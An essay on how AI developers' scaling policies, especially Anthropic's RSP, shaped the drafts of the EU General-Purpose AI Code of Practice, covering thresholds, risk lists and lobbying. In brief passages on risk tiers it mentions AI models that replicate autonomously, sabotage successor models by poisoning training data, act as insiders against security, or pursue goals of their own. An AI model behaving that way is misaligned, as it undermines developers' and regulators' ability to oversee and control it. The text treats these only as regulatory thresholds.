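# Developer scaling policies as the model for the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

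## Company scaling policies and the EU AI Act before drafting began (2023 to mid-2024)

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary code that the European Union published on 10 July 2025. It covers large AI models that can do many kinds of task and that other firms build products on. Signing it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter write down in advance how they will judge and limit severe risks, define risk tiers, and report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI.

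Before drafting of the Code began, several AI companies had already written their own policies with much the same structure. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and in May 2024 sixteen companies each promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one. The AI Act was developed separately and became law in the summer of 2024. It set broad duties for developers of the most capable models but included very little on how to carry them out. The Code had to supply that detail, and people still argue over how much of it came from the companies.

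### The if-then logic of Anthropic's first policy

In a company framework, the developer promises to put specified protections in place before going further if a model can do some specified dangerous thing, and to stop if those protections are not ready. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on this rule, because it requires little of them until a test shows the danger.

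The idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) credited both in version 1.0 of its RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Other company rules covered bias, misinformation and privacy.

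Anthropic then defined a ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and, in Anthropic's view, its contemporaries, which might offer some information relevant to a biological weapon but too unreliably to be of practical use. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, which it conceded meant "building the airplane while flying it", but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

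Each level required two sets of protections. Deployment measures, such as filters against misuse, had to be ready before anyone used the model. Containment measures, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained the model, because someone who stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could do harm with it even if Anthropic never released it.

Developers cannot easily stop a training run at an exact level of ability, so the tests had to give early warning. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computation needed to reach the same ability without improvements in training methods. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For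 example, if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the test should trigger at 10. A model just under 10 that did not trigger the test could grow to just under 40 before the next one, still well short of 60.

What followed a triggered test depended on how ready Anthropic was:

- If the containment measures for the next level already existed, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
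- If they did not, it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write new tests and amend the policy before it resumed.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already gone past the line, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

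Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was sensible, because a commitment to pause means little if the company lacks the money to do it.

Anthropic made all of these decisions itself, with no regulator involved. Its board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to oversee it from outside, and a Responsible Scaling Officer on its staff reported on progress each quarter. Outsiders know about compliance in the first year mainly from Anthropic's own review, published in its log of RSP versions (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. The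 lapse over the margin looks the most serious, since the fourfold testing interval was safe only if the margin held.

### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Biological weapons were the first area of misuse that Anthropic set out to test, but in 2023 it had not yet decided what level of model ability would call for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, set such a level and introduced the term "capability threshold" for it. From then on, "ASL" referred only to the safeguards. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy one. Anthropic compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could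 achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise when they start.

Anthropic first checks whether a newly trained model is notably more capable than the last model that went through full testing, which means either a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. If it is, Anthropic does a full assessment, which it aims to finish within about a month. Staff identify the most likely ways an attacker could use the model and test it for the skills each would need. They test a version without safety training because an attacker might steal the weights or get around the refusals. They also forecast how much the scores could rise with further training before the next round of testing. The findings go into a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling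 Officer use to make their decision.

If Anthropic cannot make the case that the model is well below the threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. Crossing the CBRN threshold triggers both the deployment and security standards of ASL-3. Under the deployment standard, Anthropic must show through adversarial testing that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the released system, and that it can find and close any breach quickly. Under the security standard, it must protect the weights against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees, which it expected to take 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. The security standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

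If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 at once, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If that was not possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete its weights, and it would not train an equally capable model until it met the security standard. Anthropic wrote that such steps "should rarely be necessary".

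Version 2.0 gave outsiders fewer fixed requirements to check. In 2023 Anthropic had expected ASL-3 adversarial testing to take world-class experts in each subject at least many dozens of hours. The new version set no hours or pass mark and specified only what the testing had to demonstrate. It also dropped the sixfold margin, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, and turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that prompted more investigation but no automatic upgrade. Anthropic argued that fixed tests go out of date and can miss new risks or trigger too early, which is plausible and partly supported by its first-year lapses. But the new standard required a convincing case, and under the RSP Anthropic's own executives decided whether the case was convincing.

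Two smaller revisions came in 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a second CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security and a written case on the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. One that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4 security. Version 2.2, in May, made only one minor change, which Anthropic describes as a revised footnote. The ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier exemption had covered only those working for a state. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, came in February 2026.

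### The clause on competitors

Anthropic also wrote in version 2.0, in a footnote to the rules for changing the policy, that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

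The first RSP had no such clause. Its nearest equivalent covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in consultation with governments. The policy measured a model's danger against a baseline of existing tools, but left out other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic therefore had to guard against a danger from its own model even if competitors' models already posed the same danger.

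Both positions have merit. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, Anthropic's restraint protects few people, and the company may lose customers and influence. But every developer can reason this way, and the clause would apply when competition was most intense, which is also when safeguards matter most. Even a sincere company cannot solve this problem alone, so the strongest reason for wanting something like an RSP in legislation is that a law can bind all developers, at least within its own territory.

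### Other companies, Seoul and the common elements

In version 2.0 of its RSP, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies and might inform regulators about best practice. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had already issued guidance on "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues explain in *Responsible Scaling* that the phrase refers to matching progressively higher levels of risk with progressively stricter responses. They used the guidance to assess Anthropic's policy.

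OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the later versions. OpenAI requires safeguards before release if a model reaches its "High" threshold, meaning that it significantly increases an existing danger. If a model reaches "Critical", meaning that it opens up a new kind of danger, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" by identifying how a model could cause severe harm and then working out the minimum abilities it would need to do so.

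The companies' biological thresholds share a form but differ enough that a model could in principle cross one and not another. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline. Google DeepMind asks whether help to actors with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

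On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves in an archive copy, comes close to a generic RSP. Each signer undertook to:

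- assess the risks of its most advanced models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including through security for unreleased weights;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if, in the extreme case, no mitigation could keep it below them;
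- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The signers could define thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. They also agreed to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. But they set the thresholds themselves and faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had produced none, among them Mistral, the best-known European developer in the group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

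METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024, compared the three policies then available, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three had capability thresholds and conditions for halting. Other shared features included evaluations meant to draw out a model's full abilities and plans to explore outside oversight. The December 2025 edition covers all twelve policies, and the format has become less substantial as more companies have adopted it.

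| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies that have it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
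| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that do not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How and when it will revise the policy | 12 |

All twelve policies include deployment measures, some form of oversight and a plan for revision. Fewer include the elements needed to make if-then commitments effective. Three (those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) have no capability thresholds in METR's sense, and five do not commit to testing models at full strength. METR's count records only whether an element is present, so it probably makes the weaker policies look stricter than they are. The companies have more in common in the dangers they cover than in their methods. The dangers covered most often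 are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

Article 53 of the Act requires every "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a developer that places one on the EU market, to write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text. Developers whose models carry systemic risk have further duties under Article 55.

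The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. This definition is broader than Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum number of deaths and includes harm to rights and society, which Anthropic had left to its other policies.

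Under Article 51, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model can enter this class in two ways. Either a technical assessment finds that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (ten septillion basic calculations), a threshold restated in the European Commission (2025) guidelines. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest that presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold.

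The AI Act uses computation only to determine which developers fall under the stricter rules. Anthropic used it to decide when to test a model again, and based its requirements for the model on the results.

For models in the class, Article 55(1), which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, sets out four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing;
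- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 has no capability thresholds, tiers or conditions for a pause, and it does not require a published framework or define how much risk may remain after mitigation. The Seoul signers had made a more definite promise, agreeing to set a risk limit and, as a last resort, to stop if they could not stay within it. But Article 55 is law that a regulator can enforce, and it contains no exception for a developer whose competitors behave worse.

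### Why the Act left the detail to a code

Neither the Parliament nor the Council, the EU's two law-making bodies, had proposed codes of practice for general-purpose AI models. Negotiators added the codes in the closing talks on the AI Act, which left no public record. The idea apparently goes back to a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested rules for these models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, with European standards to follow later.

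There was also a practical reason to use a code. European product law usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. No such standard existed for evaluating a frontier model, and the duties were to apply from 2 August 2025, so a code would serve as a stopgap. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published", and Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage revision of the codes as standards emerge.

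Under Article 56, in the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page, a code should identify the types and sources of systemic risk and set out "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office may invite national authorities and all providers of general-purpose models to take part, while civil society, academics and other industry "may support the process". Drafters had to finish by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules.

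The article told the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account, and by mid-2024 the Seoul commitments, which governments had announced and the main developers had signed, were an obvious candidate. It also expressly gave the companies it regulated a role in the drafting. Lawmakers left a gap that the company frameworks roughly fit, and only the developers had a worked-out text to fill it, though lawmakers did not oblige anyone to copy the frameworks.

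### What signing gives a developer

The Code states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, although some commentators write that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, that term means that a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is treated as complying with the requirements the standard covers, unless an authority displaces the presumption.

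Article 55(2) contradicts the commentators who say that a code of practice carries a presumption of conformity. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, whereas compliance with harmonised standards "grants providers the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standards cover the duties in question. Article 53(4) uses the same wording for the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. If the legislators had wanted a code to carry the presumption, they could have listed it beside the standards.

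Article 56 does not change this. It provides for an official assessment of whether a code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, but a favourable assessment does not establish that a given signatory has done what it promised. As adopted in 2024, the article also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". That would have raised the code's status, but the provision did not mention a presumption either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed the provision. Under the amended text in *Article 56*, the Commission alone assesses the code, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the Board, on which the member states sit. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although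 the approval procedure no longer exists. The term presumably now means a code that the Commission has found adequate.

Signing the Code still has value because it makes compliance easier to prove. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It has to persuade the regulator that its method is good enough, and then that it followed the method. For a signatory, the Code largely settles the method, so what remains is mostly whether the developer followed it. When the Code came out, AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described the benefit as less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance.

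That advantage gave the developers a strong interest in the drafting. A company whose existing framework already met the Code's requirements could comply with little extra work, while a company without a framework would have to write one or work out an alternative and defend it to the Commission.

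## Drafting the Code and the lobbying around it (September 2024 to June 2025)

The AI Act told the AI Office to encourage codes of practice, but Commission officials did not write this one. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts prepared the drafts. There were thirteen of them. One group covered the transparency and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. The other three wrote what became the safety chapter:

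- risk assessment, under Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna;
- technical risk mitigation, under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner;
- governance, under Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament.

The AI Office looked for expertise and independence, including having no financial interest in the outcome. It also gave the chairs legal advice and organisational support.

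### How the rounds ran

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developers had their own workshop on 23 October. A public consultation had already received 427 submissions.

In each round the chairs published a draft, met the working groups, collected written comments and revised the text. For the first draft, each group met on its own day, selected participants spoke, everyone could question the chairs, and the chairs then reported to the full plenary (European Office of Cyprus, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024).

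| Draft | Published | Comments due | Form | Risks every signatory had to assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 22 measures | 6 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 21 commitments with numerical targets | 5 |
| Third | March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 commitments, no targets | 4 |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs had three more to work through 354 submissions and publish the second. The chairs warned in December that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. An unchanged clause is therefore weak evidence that anyone had agreed to it. The final text came out more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

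Developers had more chances to comment than anyone else, because they could comment alongside the other participants and the chairs also held workshops for them. This followed from the AI Act, which gave civil society and academics only a supporting role.

### The framework and its risk tiers

The chairs required a framework from the start. Under Measure 7 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories would adopt a Safety and Security Framework setting out how they assessed and limited systemic risks, and make it available. The chairs described its logic with a formula: if a developer finds that a model has capability X, it must have mitigations Y in place, guided by performance indicators Z. The company frameworks use the same if-then rule.

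Developers would sort dangerous capabilities, tendencies and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, with at least one tier that would be intolerable without safeguards. They would match safeguards to the tiers, estimate when they expected to build a model that showed the warning signs, and state in advance when they would stop development or withdraw a model. The chairs left the tiers undefined and asked participants what they should be, and whether "a nascent standard or a consensus" was already forming.

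The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) allowed developers to define their risk tiers by model capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the scale of use, but required a tier at which each risk they identified became unacceptable. Where possible, the tiers would be on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would have let the AI Office see whether one company tolerated more risk than another.

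The December draft also set numerical key performance indicators for many commitments. Some were simple completeness checks, such as whether 100 per cent of identified risks had an unacceptable tier. Others were targets for staff time. When testing for the highest risks, a developer would aim to spend 75 per cent as many engineering hours drawing out a model's full abilities as it spent on its largest non-safety project. A large developer would also aim to spend 10 per cent of its research hours on exploratory safety research.

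In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs removed both the common scale and the indicators. They wrote that a common scale contradicted the freedom they had given developers to define tiers in different ways, and that the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet an indicator without serving its purpose. The second objection is fair when applied to counting engineering hours. The first is weaker, since the chairs could have resolved the contradiction by giving developers less freedom.

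Some requirements became firmer in March. Tiers had to be measurable, and developers had to show how each one related to a harmful outcome. Developers also had to write down "acceptance criteria" for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. These had to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or experts, or with AI Office guidance where it existed. If a risk was unacceptable, the developer had to reduce it, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and then assess it again before going on. But the chairs now required tiers only for the risks on the Code's main list, because participants had told them tiers did not suit every kind of risk.

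To show what a tier might look like, the chairs gave two partial examples, without endorsing the content of either:

- For cyberattacks, the unacceptable tier was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. Before reaching it, a developer would need a level of security that, the chairs noted, did not yet exist.
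- For loss of control, it was a model that sabotages the development of later models, for instance by poisoning their training data. Here the developer had to keep the model from ever reaching the tier.

The chairs departed from the if-then rule on security. The December draft held signatories to "SL3", a security level defined by RAND, a US research institute. The chairs described it as protection against well-resourced attackers short of a state, including insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aimed at roughly the same attackers, but it took effect at a capability threshold. The chairs applied SL3 to the unreleased weights of every model with systemic risk, from before training onwards. In March, after complaints that the specific measures were too prescriptive, they kept the goal and turned the measures into examples. They also counted AI models among the possible insiders.

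### Model Reports

In November the chairs proposed a Safety and Security Report for every model with systemic risk that a signatory developed, whether or not it reached the market. The report would contain the results of risk assessment before and after safeguards, and any cost-benefit analysis behind a release. The signatory would have to send the AI Office the same version it used for its own decision, and do so before making that decision. Signatories would also publish their frameworks and reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets.

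The December draft was easier on developers. The renamed Model Report covered only models placed on the EU market, and was due at release. The chairs also dropped the rule that the AI Office must see the same document the company used internally, and instead required the report to contain the reasoning the company used to justify its decision. Some respondents had said that the old rule was a burden and would harm internal decision-making, for example because legal departments might insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs did not identify these respondents, but the objection is one that a developer would make.

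That was a real loss for the regulator, because a company can more easily give a flattering account in a document written for the AI Office than in the working document its executives use. But the legal-department problem is plausible, and a rule that discouraged staff from writing down their worries would have defeated its own purpose.

By March the chairs had specified the report's contents in much more detail. It had to give a clear chain of reasoning for why the risk was acceptable, with a safety margin, and state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Developers also had to describe how they intended the model to behave, such as the principles it should follow and the requests it should refuse.

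The commitments on updates and publication became looser. Earlier drafts had developers rerun tests at least every six months after release. To avoid unnecessary work, the chairs replaced this fixed cycle with triggers such as a serious incident or a marked change in the model's abilities. The promise to publish frameworks and reports had narrowed to publishing information relevant to systemic risk where this was necessary for assessing and mitigating it.

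### Evaluation by outsiders

Participants disagreed openly about independent testing, the one dispute in which the chairs set out what each side wanted. The November draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. It left open when testing was appropriate and who was qualified to do it. Developers also had to describe when their decisions would need input or authorisation from outsiders, including government bodies such as the AI Office.

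Some of those who responded wanted stricter requirements and others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Developers in particular argued that there were still few qualified assessors, that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could turn into pre-approval by another name. In the European Commission's December draft, the chairs settled on two situations in which a developer needed outside assessors before release:

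- it could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market;
- it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment needed sensitive national security information.

Even then, a developer that looked in good faith for a qualified assessor and found none could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also disagree with an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement in the Model Report. The reference to authorisation was also removed. Developers only had to state whether outsiders had input into their decisions, and the chairs stated that neither input nor authorisation was necessary.

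In March the chairs reversed the default, so that signatories would obtain independent assessments before placing a model on the market "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". They kept the exception for developers that could not find an assessor. They also set out what assessors needed, such as enough computing power and access to a version of the model without safeguards, and gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. The figure was useful because pre-release testing had often been hurried, but it was not binding.

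Testing after release was less contentious. In December the chairs proposed a "safe harbour", under which developers would not punish outside researchers who tested a released model in good faith. Few respondents had objected to the measure in its earlier form.

### The list of risks

Every version listed risks that all signatories must assess, and the list became shorter each time. The November version had six entries: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination.

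In December the chairs folded automated AI research into a broader entry called "loss of human oversight", which left five risks on the mandatory list. They also narrowed the entry on manipulation to harmful manipulation. Signatories only had to consider a separate group of risks, including privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and threats to critical infrastructure. In March the chairs moved discrimination to this optional group, which left cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as the four mandatory risks.

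During drafting, the Code moved towards the dangers that company frameworks most often cover, with harmful manipulation as the clear exception. The AI Act itself supported a broader scope, since it also counts harm to fundamental rights.

The December draft set out the considerations the chairs had used to choose the risks. Most concerned the harm itself, such as how fast it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. Another was whether international reports on AI already recognised the risk. Company practice could have shaped the list through a further consideration, "established practice", which meant that developers, scientists or others had already shown they could assess some aspect of the risk. Companies had spent two years building tests for weapons and hacking skills and far less time on tests for large-scale discrimination, so this consideration probably favoured the risks they had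 chosen to study. The chairs had a practical reason to include it, because requiring companies to measure a risk that nobody knows how to measure would mostly create paperwork.

### What the drafters said they drew on

The chairs left little direct evidence of where the structure came from. In the conclusion to the European Commission's November draft, they listed as sources existing best practices, the consultation, the workshop with developers, international approaches and, "most importantly, the AI Act itself". The international approaches they named included the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, a G7 code of conduct, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. They did not name the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

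In the opening statement of the November draft, the chairs wrote that they drew on research, international approaches, other EU codes of practice and the experience of working group members. In December they added "industry best practice" and the experience of providers, and they kept both in March. With these additions the chairs acknowledged influence from the companies, but did not tie any particular clause to them.

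Two provisions come closer. The chairs twice cited outcome 3.VIII of the Seoul commitments as the model for the rule that developers must be open about outside input into their decisions. In both December and March, they told signatories to keep their frameworks up to date by taking account of other developers' frameworks "or similar policies" that were publicly available. The December draft also had an indicator for whether a framework was as rigorous, broad and deep as those of other developers with similar risks. The chairs clearly knew the company frameworks and expected signatories to compare their own with them.

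Much of the rest came from established risk management. The chairs wrote in December that their main aim for identifying, analysing and evaluating risk was to match existing standards in that field. For governance they relied on the Institute of Internal Auditors' "Three Lines" model, which separates the people who take risks from those who oversee them and those who audit both groups. Under that model a large developer would appoint a chief risk officer and have internal auditors report to its board. For cybersecurity they cited international and US technical standards.

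The strongest sign of direct borrowing is in the November draft, which suggested that developers collect evidence at regular milestones during training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic had used the same measure and the same multiple in its RSP since 2023, and the chairs did not explain their choice. In December they changed the example to every two- to fourfold increase, and in March they made it one of several ways to set milestones. The match is too specific to be a coincidence, though it could have come through shared research literature. Together with the citations of Seoul, it suggests that the drafters took the sequence of steps from risk management and probably took the tiers and if-then rules from the companies, at least partly by way of Seoul.

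### Objections from the companies

In February 2025, with several months of drafting still to come, Meta ruled out signing the Code as it then stood. PulseZ reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, considered the Code unworkable, and that his counterpart at Google, Kent Walker, thought it was a step in the wrong direction. Both companies argued that it demanded more than the AI Act did. They objected shortly before an international AI summit in Paris, where Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the closing speech.

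The argument that the Code exceeded the Act has some force. Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, external assessors or safe harbours for researchers, and a code that explains how to comply with a law should not quietly add to it. But the Act's duties to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks mean little until someone decides what they require, and any answer would have contained more than the Act. Karine Caunes, who runs Digihumanism, argued that the Code was supposed to go further than the law.

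The third draft followed about a month later, and several of its changes suited the companies. It dropped the numerical targets, the common scale, the six-monthly retesting and a duty to gather information about risks through licence agreements with customers. The drafts do not establish that the companies won these changes by threatening not to sign. The chairs attributed most of the revisions either to their own second thoughts or to "stakeholder feedback", which covered 336 submissions, without naming anyone. In the same draft, they also made external assessment harder to avoid, against the developers' stated wishes. The two changes that fit most closely with developers' objections, on pre-release assessment and on internal documents, came in December, before Meta's announcement.

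Shortly before the Code came out, a group of European executives lobbied over the timetable rather than the text, asking the Commission to delay the AI Act's obligations by two years. The Commission kept to its date for general-purpose models.

### Demands from safety researchers and rights groups

Safety researchers wanted a stricter Code. A coalition that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote to the chairs with four demands, according to PulseZ. The letter seems to belong to the period between the second and third drafts, because the complaints that PulseZ reports alongside it fit the December text. Some of the demands fared better than others in March:

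- *Mandatory independent assessment.* The March draft made outside assessment the default before release, though with exceptions. This is the closest match between a demand and a later change.
- *More time to examine risky models before release.* The chairs' example of 20 business days was new in March.
- *Clear safety thresholds beyond which a model is too dangerous to use.* The chairs required every developer to set such thresholds for the listed risks but set none themselves.
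- *Ways to deal with unforeseen risks.* The November draft already called for open-ended testing to find new risks, so the letter cannot be where this came from.

The letter may not have caused the first two changes, although they match it in timing and content. Other participants had been asking for mandatory testing since the first draft, and the letter may have strengthened a demand the chairs were already considering.

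Rights groups had a harder time. Sarah Andrew of the campaign group Avaaz pointed out that Article 1 of the AI Act names the protection of fundamental rights as an aim, while the Code treated most risks to those rights as extra points to consider. She argued that if the list of risks was wrong, everything built on it would be wrong too. The chairs then moved discrimination off the main list, the opposite of what she wanted. Some academics and campaigners felt ignored and considered walking out, and Caunes called the exercise pointless if it only made the decisions look fair. No group had formally left at that point.

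### Private meetings in the last weeks

The most serious complaint about access came at the end. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), published on 30 June, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive sight of the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit. They argued that the preferences of a handful of firms were about to outweigh those of the more than 1,000 participants who had worked on the Code.

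Nemitz and Oueslati thought some people in the EU had come to judge the Code by how many big companies signed it, partly to look friendly to innovation and partly to calm relations with Washington, where President Trump had criticised the EU's AI rules. This meant a company could weaken the text by threatening not to sign. They thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using. The AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not, and the Commission could still have given the Code general validity then without their signatures.

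The accusation is credible but hard to test. Nemitz knew the Commission from the inside and Oueslati followed the rules for general-purpose models closely, but both wanted a strong Code. They did not name the companies that had seen the text or the clauses that had changed. The Act invited developers into the process, so meeting with them was not improper in itself. Showing them a text that the other participants could not see is harder to defend, because those participants could not answer objections to wording they had never read.

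The chairs published no further draft between March and the final text in July. They explained their changes between earlier drafts, but for the last round, when the companies allegedly had private access, the public has only the March draft and the finished Code.

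## The final text: the required safety framework and its risk tiers (July 2025)

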